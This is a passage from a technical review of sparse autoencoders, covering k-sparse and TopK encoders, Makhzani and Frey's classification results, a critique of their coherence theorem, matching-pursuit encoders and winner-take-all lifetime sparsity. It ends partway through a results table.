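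*SoftSAE* (2026), by Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, describes an autoencoder that learns how many units each input needs. Its training gradually lowers the target k and sharpens an initially soft selection, and removing this annealing made reconstruction slightly worse. *TopK Language Models* (2025) describes another gradual transition, for a language model with the top-k rule built into its own layers. The number of winners stays fixed while the contribution of the losing units fades to zero during training.

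e2eml.school's *k-sparse layer for neural networks* reports that a variation of the schedule did not work well for its application. It instead makes rarely selected units learn faster whenever they are selected. This cannot help a unit that is never selected, whereas DeSieno's conscience helps neglected units win.

### Keeping more units at test time

After training, Makhzani and Frey used the hidden activations as features for a classifier. They kept the αk largest activations rather than the k largest, with α at least 1 and chosen on validation data, and found that this gave slightly better classification. The best values were α = 3 on MNIST and α = 2 on NORB, a collection of photographs of toys. With k = 25 on MNIST, the classifier therefore received 75 nonzero features out of 1,000, and with k = 150 on NORB, it received 300 out of 4,000, which is 7.5% of the units in both cases.

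Coates and Ng (2011) found strong support for the idea that the encoder used for classification need not match the one used in training. In *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, they compared many combinations of training method and encoder on image data. A good encoder mattered more than the training method, and a dictionary of randomly chosen training examples worked just as well as a trained one.

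A classifier can use extra units that would spoil a reconstruction. In the example with the input (3, 4), adding the second atom's activation of 4 to the reconstruction doubles the vertical part of the image. A classifier does not add the atoms together, and can give this activation any useful weight, including a negative one. Gao and colleagues later measured the reconstruction error when a trained autoencoder keeps more units than it did in training. The error fell for values slightly above k and then rose substantially, which they describe as a sort of overfitting to k. They credit Makhzani and Frey with the first part of this finding, although the 2013 gain was in classification accuracy, and tripling k, as on MNIST, is more than a slight increase.

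The commenter who raised marginal regression proposed a smoother cut-off, but Makhzani and Frey kept the hard one. The smoother version would have multiplied each activation by the probability that it would still rank among the top k if half the units were switched off at random. With k = 25, the 25 largest activations would keep their full value, the 50th would keep about half, and the 75th would keep almost nothing.

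### From dots to whole digits

The value of k determines what the atoms look like. Makhzani and Frey trained 1,000-unit autoencoders on MNIST with different values of k and displayed the atoms as images. When k is large, the atoms are very local, little more than dots and short fragments of strokes. As k falls, fewer atoms reconstruct each digit, so each atom covers more of it and the strokes grow longer. At k = 10, many atoms resemble whole digits, and the network no longer breaks its input into parts. The atoms learned from NORB change in the same way.

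Both extremes work poorly with a simple classifier. A dot occurs in almost any digit, so it provides little information about which one it is, and a linear classifier has limited ability to combine many dots into a shape. Makhzani and Frey thought such local features could still be useful as the first layer of a deeper network, where later layers can combine them. At the other extreme, an atom that resembles one way of writing a 4 fits only the images that look like it. Strokes of intermediate length occur in several digits but still help to tell them apart.

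*Rate-Distortion Auto-Encoders* (2013) reports the same progression in a network without any explicit sparsity constraint, trained on 20,000 MNIST images. The network trades reconstruction error against a measure of how much information its code carries. Its features were localized when it had to reconstruct accurately, and went from blobs to pen strokes and even full digits as more error was allowed. So a tight restriction on the code may be what makes features global, and a small k is one way to impose it.

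Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, returned to MNIST with newer sparse autoencoders and tried to say which point in the progression is best. They trained networks with different dictionary sizes and different numbers of active units, all with the same reconstruction error, and calculated how many bits it takes to transmit the code for one image. A rough upper bound is

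L0 × (B + log₂ D)

where B is the number of bits for the value of each active unit and D is the number of units, so that log₂ D bits identify which unit is active. A dense code is long because it contains many values. A very sparse code needs a much larger dictionary to reach the same error, and identifying each active unit then takes more bits. The shortest description lay between the two, and its atoms were strokes that could belong to several digits. The denser codes had point-like atoms, and the sparsest had atoms resembling complete images from the training set.

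Makhzani and Frey held the dictionary at 1,000 atoms and let the reconstruction get worse as k fell, while Ayonrinde and colleagues held the error constant and let the dictionary grow. The first experiment was judged by classification accuracy and the second by description length. Strokes did better in both, which makes it less likely that the preference for them is an accident of one setup.

### Classification with fixed features

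Makhzani and Frey compared the k-sparse autoencoder with other methods by training each network without labels, freezing its weights, and training a logistic regression classifier on its features. They used MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of the digits 0 to 9, and a version of NORB with 24,300 training images and 24,300 test images in five categories: animals, people, aeroplanes, trucks and cars.

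The main competitors were dropout and denoising, two other ways of preventing an autoencoder from merely copying its input. Dropout switches off randomly chosen hidden units at each training step. A denoising autoencoder receives an image with some pixels deleted and is trained to reconstruct the original. Makhzani told the reviewers that he and his coauthor had searched for good dropout rates and noise levels, and that the results for both methods agreed with those in the original papers.

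On MNIST, the k-sparse autoencoder with 1,000 units and k = 25 had an error rate of 1.35%, compared with 1.60% for the best network trained with dropout and denoising. On NORB, with 4,000 units and k = 150, its error rate was 8.6%, compared with 9.5% for the best competitor. The MNIST lead of 25 images out of 10,000 is suggestive at most, because chance alone would produce differences with a standard deviation of about 17 images if the two classifiers made their errors independently. The NORB lead of about 220 images is firmer, but the test images show only 25 different toys from many angles and under different lighting, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated images would.

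Results for different values of k bear more directly on the original question, because they compare the same network at different levels of sparsity:

| k on MNIST | Share of units active in training | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 2.10% |
| 25 | 2.5% | 1.35% |
| 40 | 4% | 1.54% |

Reducing k from 25 to 10 adds 75 errors, far more than chance would explain, while the difference between 25 and 40 is only 19 images. Sparsity clearly affects the features, but more sparsity is not always better, and the k-sparse autoencoder does worse than the best dropout and denoising network if k is too small. The experiment does not isolate sparsity perfectly, since the schedule for k and the choice of α also affect the result. At α = 3, the best MNIST classifier used codes three times as dense as those the autoencoder learned to produce.

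The paper also lacked a comparison with the fast encoders of Coates and Ng, which the anonymous reviewer requested. These encoders are natural alternatives to the k-sparse rule, and Coates and Ng had reported state-of-the-art results with them on NORB two years earlier. Makhzani had already explained the difference to another commenter. Coates and Ng used a fixed threshold and applied it only after training, whereas the k-sparse autoencoder uses an adaptive threshold both during and after training and so controls exactly how many units are active.

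### Results after fine-tuning

In further experiments, Makhzani and Frey used k-sparse autoencoders only to set the starting weights of a classifier. They trained one autoencoder on the images and another on the codes of the first, used both to initialize a network with two hidden layers, and then fine-tuned the network by adjusting all its weights using the labels. Networks initialized in the same way from dropout autoencoders did better in these experiments.

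| Test | k-sparse | Best dropout or denoising competitor |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fixed features | 1.35% | 1.60% |
| NORB, fixed features | 8.6% | 9.5% |
| MNIST, deep and fine-tuned | 0.97% | 0.85% |
| NORB, deep and fine-tuned | 7.4% | 7.0% |

After fine-tuning, the difference is 12 images on MNIST, well within the range of chance, and about 100 on NORB. These differences are not evidence that k-sparse networks are worse in general, but they limit the paper's main claim, that the method classifies better than denoising autoencoders and networks trained with dropout. The claim holds for fixed features with a linear classifier but not for the deep, fine-tuned networks, which had the lowest error rates in the paper.

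The reversal may have occurred because each network kept its own form of regularization during fine-tuning. The dropout networks continued to drop units at random, and the k-sparse networks continued to keep only their αk largest activations. Dropout's advantage may therefore come from its strong protection against overfitting in the labelled stage rather than from better features, but the experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

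### The claimed advantages

The first advantage Makhzani and Frey listed was better classification than other methods, including restricted Boltzmann machines, an older kind of two-layer network that learns a probability distribution over its inputs. They also claimed that k-sparse autoencoders are simple to train and encode very quickly, which makes them suitable for large problems "where conventional sparse coding algorithms cannot be applied".

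The training procedure adds only one operation to that of an ordinary autoencoder, though the schedule for k also requires choosing a starting value and a rate of decrease. The claim that the k-sparse autoencoder is fast is based on operation counts. Encoding an MNIST image with 1,000 units takes one multiplication by a 784 × 1,000 matrix, or 784,000 scalar multiplications, followed by the selection of the largest values. Graphics processors do this very efficiently. Orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard sparse coding method, adds one atom at a time and recalculates the contributions of all the chosen atoms after each addition. Makhzani wrote in the open review that this requires k matrix inversions for every training example. The method had worked on MNIST but was too slow to get working properly on NORB.

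The claim about large problems is too strong if taken literally, at least with NORB as the example, because Coates and Ng had included sparse coding in their NORB experiments in 2011. Makhzani and Frey did show that their method made a dictionary of 4,000 atoms practical on a data set where their own attempt at matching pursuit had failed. In the abstract of his doctoral thesis, *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Autoencoders* (2018), Makhzani still described his sparse autoencoders as very fast and suited to large problems, but no longer claimed that they classify better than the alternatives.

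## When one top-k step finds the right sparse code

Makhzani and Frey derived the k-sparse autoencoder from an iterative algorithm for finding sparse codes. They proved that the algorithm's first step selects the right atoms when overlap is low. The proof is sound, but its condition is so strict that one of the two best autoencoders in their paper could not have met it.

### Finding a sparse code by repeated correction

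Sparse recovery is the task of finding the code z, given a dictionary W and an input x = Wz that is a weighted sum of at most k atoms. Most of the difficulty is in finding the support set, which is the set of positions where z is nonzero. Once the support set is known, an ordinary least-squares fit gives the coefficients, which are the values at those positions.

Makhzani and Frey used a method called iterative thresholding with inversion. It starts from z = 0 and repeats two steps:

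1. Estimate the support set. Compute z + Wᵀ(x − Wz) and let Γ be the positions of its k largest entries.
2. Solve for the coefficients. Choose the values on Γ that minimize ‖x − W_Γz_Γ‖², which are (W_ΓᵀW_Γ)⁻¹W_Γᵀx, and set all other entries to zero.

The first round starts from an estimate of zero, so the method ranks the entries of Wᵀx. If the atoms have length one, Wᵀx equals z + Hz, where z is the true code and H = WᵀW − I contains the inner products between different atoms. If the atoms are also orthogonal, H is zero and the first round finds the exact code. The atoms of an overcomplete dictionary cannot all be orthogonal, so Hz adds an error to each entry. *Message Passing Algorithms for Compressed Sensing* (2009) treats this error as random noise. Setting the small entries to zero removes much of the noise, so the next round starts from a better estimate.

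Suppose the atoms are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.825), k is 2 and the input is (2, 1, 0), which is twice the first atom plus the second. The inner products are 2, 1 and 1.2, so the first round wrongly selects the first and third atoms. Least squares gives them coefficients of 1.81 and 0.48 and leaves a residual of (0, 0.81, −0.39). The second round adds each atom's inner product with the residual to its current coefficient, which gives 1.81, 0.81 and 0.48. It therefore selects the first two atoms, and least squares returns the exact coefficients, 2 and 1.

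### From the algorithm to the autoencoder

Dictionary learning usually alternates between finding codes for the current dictionary and updating the dictionary while the codes stay fixed. Makhzani and Frey fixed only the support sets, so the atoms and coefficients could change together. They then made two approximations.

They kept only the first support estimate, the k largest entries of Wᵀx. This is the encoder of the k-sparse autoencoder, apart from the offset b, which accounts for the mean of the data. They also avoided the matrix inversion. The matrix that turns x into the best coefficients is the P_Γ that minimizes ‖x − W_ΓP_Γx‖², and instead of solving for it they took one gradient step towards it. The gradient is

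2W_Γᵀ(W_ΓP_Γx − x)xᵀ

which is the reconstruction error passed back through the decoder to the encoder weights. Ordinary backpropagation computes exactly this, and it computes the gradient for the atoms on the way. One backward pass through the k winners therefore improves the dictionary and the approximate inverse at the same time. (The paper prints the derivative with respect to the dictionary where the derivative with respect to the activations belongs, but the argument survives the slip.)

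The second approximation can still cause errors after training. A trained k-sparse autoencoder outputs W_Γᵀx, which matches the least-squares solution for every input only if the selected atoms are orthogonal to one another. The autoencoder can therefore select the right atoms but give them the wrong activations.

### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 3.1 of the paper concerns only the selection. Let μ be the coherence of the dictionary, the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms. Assume that x = Wz exactly, that all atoms have length one, and that z has k positive coefficients, z₁ ≥ z₂ ≥ … ≥ z_k. If

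kμ ≤ z_k / (2z₁)

then the k largest entries of Wᵀx are in the right positions.

The proof compares the lowest possible activation of a unit in the true support set with the highest possible activation of any other unit. A unit in the support set receives its own coefficient, which is at least z_k, plus contributions from the k − 1 other active atoms. Each contribution is an inner product times a coefficient, so it cannot lower the activation by more than μz₁. The activation is therefore at least z_k − (k − 1)μz₁. A unit outside the support set receives only contributions from overlap, one from each of the k active atoms, so its activation is at most kμz₁. The right units win if

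z_k − (k − 1)μz₁ > kμz₁

or equivalently (2k − 1)μ < z_k/z₁. The theorem's condition, 2kμ ≤ z_k/z₁, is slightly stronger and so guarantees this.

The ratio of coefficients matters because a large coefficient can raise the activation of a wrong unit above that of a right unit with a small coefficient. Repeating the selection largely removes this problem. Maleki (2009), in *Coherence Analysis of Iterative Thresholding Algorithms*, studied a variant without the inversion step and proved that it finds the right support set whenever k is below 1/(3.1μ), regardless of the ratio. The first round always selects the largest coefficient. As the estimates of the large coefficients improve, they interfere less, and the algorithm can select the smaller ones. The ratio affects only the number of rounds, and tripling the ratio between two successive coefficients adds one round to the bound.

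### When the top two are wrong

Now let the third atom be (0.6, 0.6, 0.53), again of length about one, and let the input be (1.1, 1, 0), which is exactly 1.1 times the first atom plus 1 times the second. The activations are 1.1, 1 and 1.26. The third is the largest because its atom overlaps with both parts of the input. The top two are therefore the third and first atoms, and the tied decoder returns (1.86, 0.76, 0.67), with a squared error of about 1.08. The theorem does not apply here, since kμ is 1.2 and the condition requires at most 0.45.

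Iteration does not correct this mistake. The best coefficients for the wrong pair are 0.54 for the first atom and 0.94 for the third, which reduce the error to 0.44. The entries for the next round are 0.54, 0.44 and 0.94, so the algorithm selects the same wrong pair in every later round. An iterative algorithm would therefore make some of the same mistakes as a one-step encoder.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With the earlier third atom, (0.4, 0.4, 0.825), the same input gives activations of 1.1, 1 and 0.84, and the top two are correct even though kμ is 0.8, still well above the bound of 0.45.

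### How far the theorem reaches

The Welch bound sets a minimum for the coherence of any dictionary. With m atoms in d dimensions,

μ ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1)))

Multiplying this minimum by k shows whether even an ideal dictionary could meet the theorem's condition, which requires kμ to be at most 0.5 because z_k cannot exceed z₁.

| Autoencoder | Dimensions | Atoms | k | Lowest possible kμ | Smallest coefficient allowed, as a share of the largest |
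|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on MNIST, 2013 | 784 | 1,000 | 25 | 0.42 | 83% |
| Best on NORB, 2013 | 2,048 | 4,000 | 150 | 2.32 | None |
| Typical size for a small language model | 768 | 24,576 | 32 | 1.14 | None |

On MNIST, the theorem can apply only if all 25 coefficients are nearly equal and the atoms are spread out as evenly as geometry allows. Pen strokes that share pixels are unlikely to be spread nearly that evenly. For the other two autoencoders, no dictionary or set of coefficients can satisfy the condition. At the language-model size, the theorem could cover at most 14 active units.

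One step can still work there. The proof assumes that every overlap is as large as the worst one and that they all add up in the harmful direction, but in practice many are small and they partly cancel. If 24,576 atoms point in random directions in 768 dimensions and 32 are active with equal coefficients, the overlaps add noise with a standard deviation of about 20% of a coefficient. The top 32 should then include about 29 of the right atoms. Unequal coefficients or learned atoms that resemble one another would lower that number.

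*DB-KSVD* (2025), a paper on scaling up classical dictionary learning, calls coherence a "blunt instrument" because it depends only on the worst pair of atoms. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that guarantees based on coherence hold only when the number of active atoms is at most on the order of the square root of the dimension. A stronger property, restricted isometry, allows many more. It requires every small group of atoms to behave almost as if its members were orthogonal, and suitable random dictionaries have it. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) calculate that, ignoring constant factors, about 920 dimensions are enough to recover 100 active concepts out of a million, whereas a guarantee based on coherence could cover at most 15 in the same space. But the guarantees from restricted isometry are for algorithms that solve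 an optimization problem for each input, so they do not extend to a single top-k step.

### Must a trained dictionary be incoherent?

Makhzani and Frey also used the theorem in reverse. They reasoned that as the autoencoder converges and its reconstruction error goes to zero, the first support estimate must be correct, so the learned dictionary "must be sufficiently incoherent".

Low reconstruction error does not imply low coherence, because the theorem shows only that low coherence is enough for success. Suppose k = 1 and the data lie along two directions 10 degrees apart. An autoencoder with one atom in each direction always selects the right atom and reconstructs every input perfectly, yet its coherence is 0.98. Low error shows that the selected atoms reconstruct the input, but not that the encoder has found a true support set, and photographs of toys have no known true code to compare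 with.

If a tied autoencoder without offsets perfectly reconstructs a sufficiently varied group of inputs that share the same k winners, those winners' atoms must be orthogonal to one another. Atoms that never win together can still be nearly identical.

Measurements suggest that the authors were right about this tendency. Costa, Fel and colleagues (*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025) trained several modern designs on MNIST and compared the total overlap between an atom and groups of other atoms. TopK learned the least coherent dictionary. They conclude that one-step encoders implicitly favour nearly orthogonal atoms, and they regard this as a limitation because the real features of the data may be strongly correlated.

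The paper also misstates a classical result on uniqueness. It cites David Donoho and Michael Elad for the claim that the sparsest code is unique if k ≤ 1 + 1/μ. Maleki cites the same work with a factor of one half, and *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) gives a proof of the bound in the form

k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

The factor of one half comes from comparing two different codes with k active atoms each. If both gave the same input, their difference would be a combination of up to 2k atoms that equals zero, which the bound rules out. The atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) show that the factor is needed. Their coherence is 0.8, so the printed bound would allow k = 2. But the input (3, 1) has two such codes: 3 times the first atom plus the second, and 2.25 times the first plus 1.25 times the third. The correct bound is 1.125, which guarantees uniqueness only for k = 1.

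For equal coefficients, the theorem's limit of k ≤ 1/(2μ) is nearly the same as the corrected bound. Maleki notes that orthogonal matching pursuit and L1 minimization are both certain to find the sparsest code within the corrected bound. Judging by coherence alone, a one-step encoder therefore performs almost as well as these methods when the coefficients are equal, but falls further behind as they become more unequal.

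### The amortisation gap

Using a trained encoder in place of a search is a form of amortised inference. The amortisation gap is the accuracy lost compared with the best code that a search could find. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that an encoder made of one linear layer and a ReLU always has such a gap if there are more features than input dimensions and at least two features can be active together.

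Their proof is by contradiction. It uses N inputs, each with a different one of the N features active, and a table of the encoder's linear outputs with one row per input and one column per unit. The inputs have only M dimensions, so the table has rank at most M, which is less than N. A perfect encoder needs the correct positive values on the diagonal and nothing positive elsewhere. When two of the inputs are added, their rows add too, so each active unit receives its own value plus an off-diagonal entry from the other row. The total must still equal the unit's own value, so that entry must be zero. The same holds for every pair, so the table is diagonal and has rank N, which contradicts the bound of M.

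O'Neill and colleagues left TopK encoders to future work. Part of their argument does not apply to a top-k rule, because the rule can discard small positive entries that a ReLU would keep, and under the conditions of Theorem 3.1 it finds every support set. But the argument about adding inputs still applies to the values of the selected entries, so no single linear layer followed by top-k selection can give the exact activations for every pair of features. O'Neill and colleagues' result concerns the worst case over all possible codes, and they point out that it is compatible with earlier proofs that one-step encoders succeed with high probability on typical inputs.

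They first tested the methods on synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three active at a time, and scored each method by the average correlation between its activations and the true ones. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, iterative sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the others. They then trained three methods, each with 16,896 atoms, on GPT-2 Small activations from 406 million tokens. To evaluate these, they had GPT-4o explain 500 features from each method and predict from the explanations where the features would be active.

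| Encoder | Normalized error | Average L0 | Dead units | Median prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer with ReLU | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | About 0.6 |
| Two layers | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Iterative, 100 steps | 0.070 | About 18.6 | 0% | About 0.6 |

A second layer improved both reconstruction and interpretability but doubled the share of dead units. The iterative method had the highest error, but it used about half as many active units, so its error is not directly comparable. Its features were no easier to interpret than those of the one-layer encoder. O'Neill and colleagues suspect they had not tuned the method well.

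### Better search or better atoms

Replacing a trained autoencoder's encoder with an iterative search tests the encoder separately from the dictionary. Mendoza-Smith (2026) did this in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* for TopK autoencoders with tied weights and only a few nonzero entries per atom. On a small Pythia language model, orthogonal matching pursuit reduced the reconstruction error by 15 to 25% at the same k. On Qwen2.5-3B, with seven nonzero entries per atom, it raised the share of the model's predictive performance preserved by the reconstruction from 0.828 to 0.901. For ordinary dense dictionaries the gain was at most 0.007, but these had 240 or 816 atoms in 2,048 dimensions, so they were not overcomplete and left little interference to correct. The encoder processed about 1.8 million tokens per second and the search 13,000.

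Barin-Pacela and colleagues found much less benefit when they measured recovery of the true features instead of reconstruction. They generated data from up to 10,000 known features, withheld certain combinations from training, and tested whether a classifier trained on the codes still worked on those combinations. An iterative search with the true dictionary reached about 97% accuracy at every size. The same search with a dictionary learned by a sparse autoencoder did not meaningfully improve on the autoencoder's encoder, because many atoms pointed in the wrong directions. Classical dictionary learning did well with up to 500 features but also failed at larger sizes.

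These findings are compatible, since a better search can make fuller use of wrong atoms and so reconstruct more accurately without finding the true features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared classifiers on eight text data sets, using real activations from Gemma-2-2B, whose true features are unknown. The classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy with classical dictionary learning and iterative search, 94.6% with a TopK autoencoder, and 95.6% with the raw activations. Dictionary learning beat TopK consistently across the data sets but barely improved on the raw activations.

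### Matching-pursuit autoencoders

If the dictionary is the main problem, the search has to be part of training. Costa and colleagues built an autoencoder, MP-SAE, whose encoder runs matching pursuit. It selects the atom with the largest inner product with the input, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats on the remainder. Mozer's 1990 staged competition worked in much the same way, but it subtracted a whole weight vector at each stage. No step of matching pursuit increases the error, so users can raise k after training without the deterioration seen in TopK autoencoders.

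On MNIST with 1,000 atoms, MP-SAE reconstructed digits better than four one-step designs at every sparsity level tested, although its tied weights gave it half as many parameters. With k fixed at 10, its reconstructions kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the others levelled off. Its dictionary was more coherent than theirs, but the atoms it selected for any one image overlapped less. The first atoms chosen tended to resemble whole digits, and later ones added strokes.

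A companion paper, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), tested the method on a tree of 20 synthetic concepts, with 11 parents, three of which had three children each. ReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders merged children with their parents. MP-SAE recovered both the separation between levels and the similarities within them, until those similarities became too strong. It also reconstructed the activations of four large vision models better than the one-step designs at comparable sparsity. The paper does not claim that MP-SAE is better in general, and notes that a greedy search may not find the best overall solution. In the failure with the atom (0.6, 0.6, 0.53), for example, matching pursuit takes the third atom and then the first, the same wrong pair as top-k, although subtracting the overlap reduces the error from 1.08 to 0.51.

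Evidence from language models is still mixed. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reviews recent experiments and concludes that the practical benefit of iterative encoders depends on the task. It cites Sun et al. (2026), who found that iterative refinement on Pythia-160M made units more selective for particular concepts and generally improved steering of the model's output. They also propose an encoder divided into groups, which aims for similar gains without iteration.

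## The winner-take-all autoencoder with lifetime sparsity

After the k-sparse autoencoder, Makhzani and Frey kept the one-step encoder but changed which activations compete. *A Winner-Take-All Method for Training Sparse Convolutional Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2014) used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. The 2015 version, *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders*, added a simpler, fully connected network, in which every unit can use the whole image. In this network, a unit's activation on one image competes with its activations on other images.

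### Ranking a unit's own activations

The network processes a mini-batch of images, usually 100, between one weight update and the next. Each update takes four steps:

1. Run all the images in the batch through the encoder.
2. For each unit, keep the largest k percent of its activations across the batch and set the rest to zero.
3. Reconstruct each image from its surviving activations.
4. Send the error back through the survivors only, and adjust the weights.

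Here k is a percentage, whereas in the k-sparse autoencoder it was a number of units. With 2,000 units, 100 images and k = 5, each unit keeps five activations. The layer keeps 10,000 out of 200,000, an average of 100 per image, but the number can vary widely from image to image.

The lifetime rule ranks each unit's activations separately, so differences in scale between units don't affect it. Doubling all of one unit's activations doesn't change which of them survive, whereas in a k-sparse autoencoder it could push other units out of the top k. The lifetime rule is instead sensitive to how strongly each image activates the units. A bold digit tends to produce larger activations than a faint one, so more of its activations survive.

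The encoder is typically a stack of ReLU layers, and the decoder is a single linear layer. Makhzani and Frey describe finding the right atoms as a highly nonlinear operation, and a deep encoder can make selections that one layer of inner products cannot. Because the decoder is linear, one can still display the atoms as pictures. In an appendix, they add that tied weights helped the fully connected networks generalize. Tying the whole encoder to a one-layer decoder requires a one-layer encoder, so some of their networks were probably shallower than the typical design. They do not say how many layers the encoders in their MNIST results had.

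Ranking adds little computation. Makhzani and Frey told their reviewers that sorting the activations takes on the order of NB log B operations for N units and a batch of B images. That is about 1.3 million operations for 2,000 units and 100 images, while multiplying 100 MNIST images by a 784 × 2,000 matrix takes 157 million multiplications. They also said that training took about ten epochs, but not for which network. They had trained the k-sparse autoencoder on MNIST for 5,000 epochs.

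### A threshold for each unit

Keeping the top 5% of a unit's activations is the same as setting a threshold that 5% of them exceed. Makhzani and Frey treat the batch as a sample from the training set, and the batch's threshold as an estimate of the one that would give the desired rate over the whole set.

With batches of 100 images, the estimate of the cut-off is rough. Across random batches, the cut-off would let through an average of about 5% of the training set, with a standard deviation of about two percentage points. A unit's effective target may therefore be 3% in one batch and 7% in the next. Batches of 1,000 would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.7 points. The batch size also limits how sparse a unit can be, because keeping one activation out of 100 is already a rate of 1%, and any lower rate needs a larger batch.

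After training, Makhzani and Frey turn off the sparsity constraint and use all the ReLU outputs as features. If they left it on, an image's features would depend on the other images in its batch, and an image presented alone would have no others to be compared with. Storing an average threshold for each unit would avoid both problems, but they do not do this. For the convolutional networks, they report that a softer constraint at test time improved classification, as keeping αk units had done in 2013. They give no separate reason for turning the constraint off in the fully connected networks.

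The classifier therefore receives a denser code than the decoder was trained on. An image left with 100 positive activations in training may have many more once the constraint is removed.

### The penalty it replaced

The lifetime rule replaced a penalty on each unit's average activation. Andrew Ng's 2011 lecture notes from Stanford, which Makhzani and Frey cite, describe this penalty for sigmoid units, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. If ρ is the target, for example 0.05, and ρ̂ is the unit's average activation over the training set, the penalty for that unit is

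ρ log(ρ/ρ̂) + (1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ̂))

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With natural logarithms and a target of 0.05, the penalty is zero when the average is 0.05, about 0.09 at 0.2, and about 0.49 at 0.5. It grows without limit as the average approaches 0 or 1. Training adds up the penalties for all units, multiplies the sum by a weight, and adds the result to the reconstruction error.

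Makhzani and Frey objected that the method works only for certain targets and that it is often very difficult to find a weight that produces a properly trained network. They also objected that the formula treats the average as a probability, which fails for ReLU units because their outputs have no upper limit. For example, a unit with activations of 4, 0, 1 and 0 has an average ρ̂ of 1.25, so 1 − ρ̂ is negative and the second logarithm is undefined.

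The penalty has two more drawbacks, which they do not mention. It controls a unit's average activation, not how often the unit is active, so a sigmoid unit that outputs 0.05 for every image meets a target of 0.05 without ever being off. It is also slow in Ng's form, because computing ρ̂ requires a pass through all the training images before backpropagating the error for any of them. The lifetime rule counts activations directly and needs only the current batch.

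Makhzani and Frey wrote that their method had "no hyper-parameter to be tuned" apart from the target rate. A reviewer replied that the learning rate, the number of units, the initialization and the activation function were hyperparameters too. The rule removes the penalty weight, but it also makes the batch size affect the sparsity.

In 2013, Makhzani and Frey objected that the penalty did not guarantee a sparse code for each input. The same objection applies to their lifetime rule, but the 2015 paper does not repeat it.

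### Why units stay alive

In a k-sparse autoencoder, a unit dies because other units always have larger activations. The lifetime rule prevents this because units don't compete with each other. With 5% sparsity and a batch of 100, every unit learns from five images per step, or 3,000 in one pass through MNIST's 60,000 training images. Even at 1%, it learns from one image per step. Makhzani and Frey could therefore drop the schedule that started with a large k and gradually lowered it. DeSieno's conscience mechanism was also designed to equalize use, but it needed thousands of presentations to do so, while the quota applies from the first batch.

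One of the reviewers noticed a gap in this guarantee, which is that a unit has to be active to learn. The comment was about the convolutional networks, but it applies here too. If a ReLU unit outputs zero for all 100 images, its five largest activations are also zero, and no error passes back through them. A unit that outputs zero on every batch is dead, and the quota cannot revive it. The reviewer suggested measuring how many filters were inactive during training. Makhzani and Frey's reply does not address the point, and the published paper still states that every unit learns from every batch.

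The guarantee therefore covers the cause of unit death that Makhzani and Frey described in 2013, in which a few units win early and keep winning, but not the case where a unit's weights have moved to a point where its ReLU always outputs zero. Such units may have been rare in their networks, but Makhzani and Frey did not publish a count.

### The costs of a quota

Although every unit has a quota, an image may lose all its activations, as input C did in the table of 16 activations. The encoder then learns nothing from that image in that step. The risk is lower in larger layers. If each unit's activations were kept for a random 5% of images, independently of the other units, an image would have a 36% chance of losing all its activations in a layer of 20 units, and practically no chance in a layer of 2,000. Real units are not independent, since a faint image can produce small activations in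 all of them, so the risk in a large layer is higher than this calculation suggests.

A single quota also suits some features better than others. Suppose one pen stroke occurs in 30% of images and another in 0.1%. In a batch of 100, the unit for the common stroke should be active about 30 times but can keep only five activations. The rare stroke appears in about one batch in ten, yet its unit may keep five activations in every batch, and the extra images pull its atom towards strokes that merely resemble the rare one. This doesn't happen if the unit outputs zero for most images, because zeros do not affect its weights, but a unit that almost always outputs zero is close to being dead.

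Makhzani and Frey told the reviewers that lifetime sparsity was meant to help the network learn "rare but useful features". They argued that a filter is uninformative if it dies or if the network uses it for every image, and that a fixed activation rate balances these extremes. This is a good argument against both extremes, but it does not show that one rate is right for every unit.

The make-up of the batch also affects what a unit learns. If a batch contained only images of the digit 1, a unit that had learned the loop of a 0 would still keep its five largest activations, provided they were positive, and would learn from the wrong digit. Shuffling the training images makes such batches very unlikely, but smaller imbalances remain.

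The earlier method of Romero and colleagues avoided empty codes by giving every image exactly one active unit. *Unsupervised Deep Feature Extraction for Remote Sensing Image Classification* (2015) explains that the algorithm stops choosing a unit once it has been active N/M times, where N is the number of images and M is the number of units. With 60,000 images and 2,000 units, each unit is active for 30 images, or 0.05% of them. The number of units therefore affects the activation rate, whereas Makhzani and Frey can choose 5% or 2% for a layer of any size. They do not cite Romero and colleagues' method.

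Later designs also combined the two kinds of limit. *AHA! an 'Artificial Hippocampal Algorithm' for Episodic Machine Learning* (2019) describes a memory model with a convolutional autoencoder that applies the 2013 top-k rule at each image position. A second rule ensures that each filter trains on at least one image per mini-batch. This rule sets only a minimum, so some filters can still be active more often than others. Ayonrinde later applied limits on each unit's activations to language-model autoencoders.

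### Atoms and classification on MNIST

The target rate affects the atoms much as k does in a k-sparse autoencoder. Makhzani and Frey trained networks with 1,000 units at rates of 10%, 5% and 2%, which correspond to averages of 100, 50 and 20 active units per image. At 10%, the atoms were very local. At 5% they were longer strokes, which gave better classification, and at 2% they were too global to divide a digit into parts. The k-sparse atoms also went from local to global as k fell from 100 to 10, so the change seems to depend more on the total number of activations than on how the rule distributes them.

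To test the features, Makhzani and Frey froze the network and trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates categories by the widest possible margin, on all 60,000 labelled images. They compared the results with those of other methods that do not use the arrangement of the pixels.

| Method | MNIST error |
|---|---|
| Autoencoder with denoising and dropout | 1.60% |
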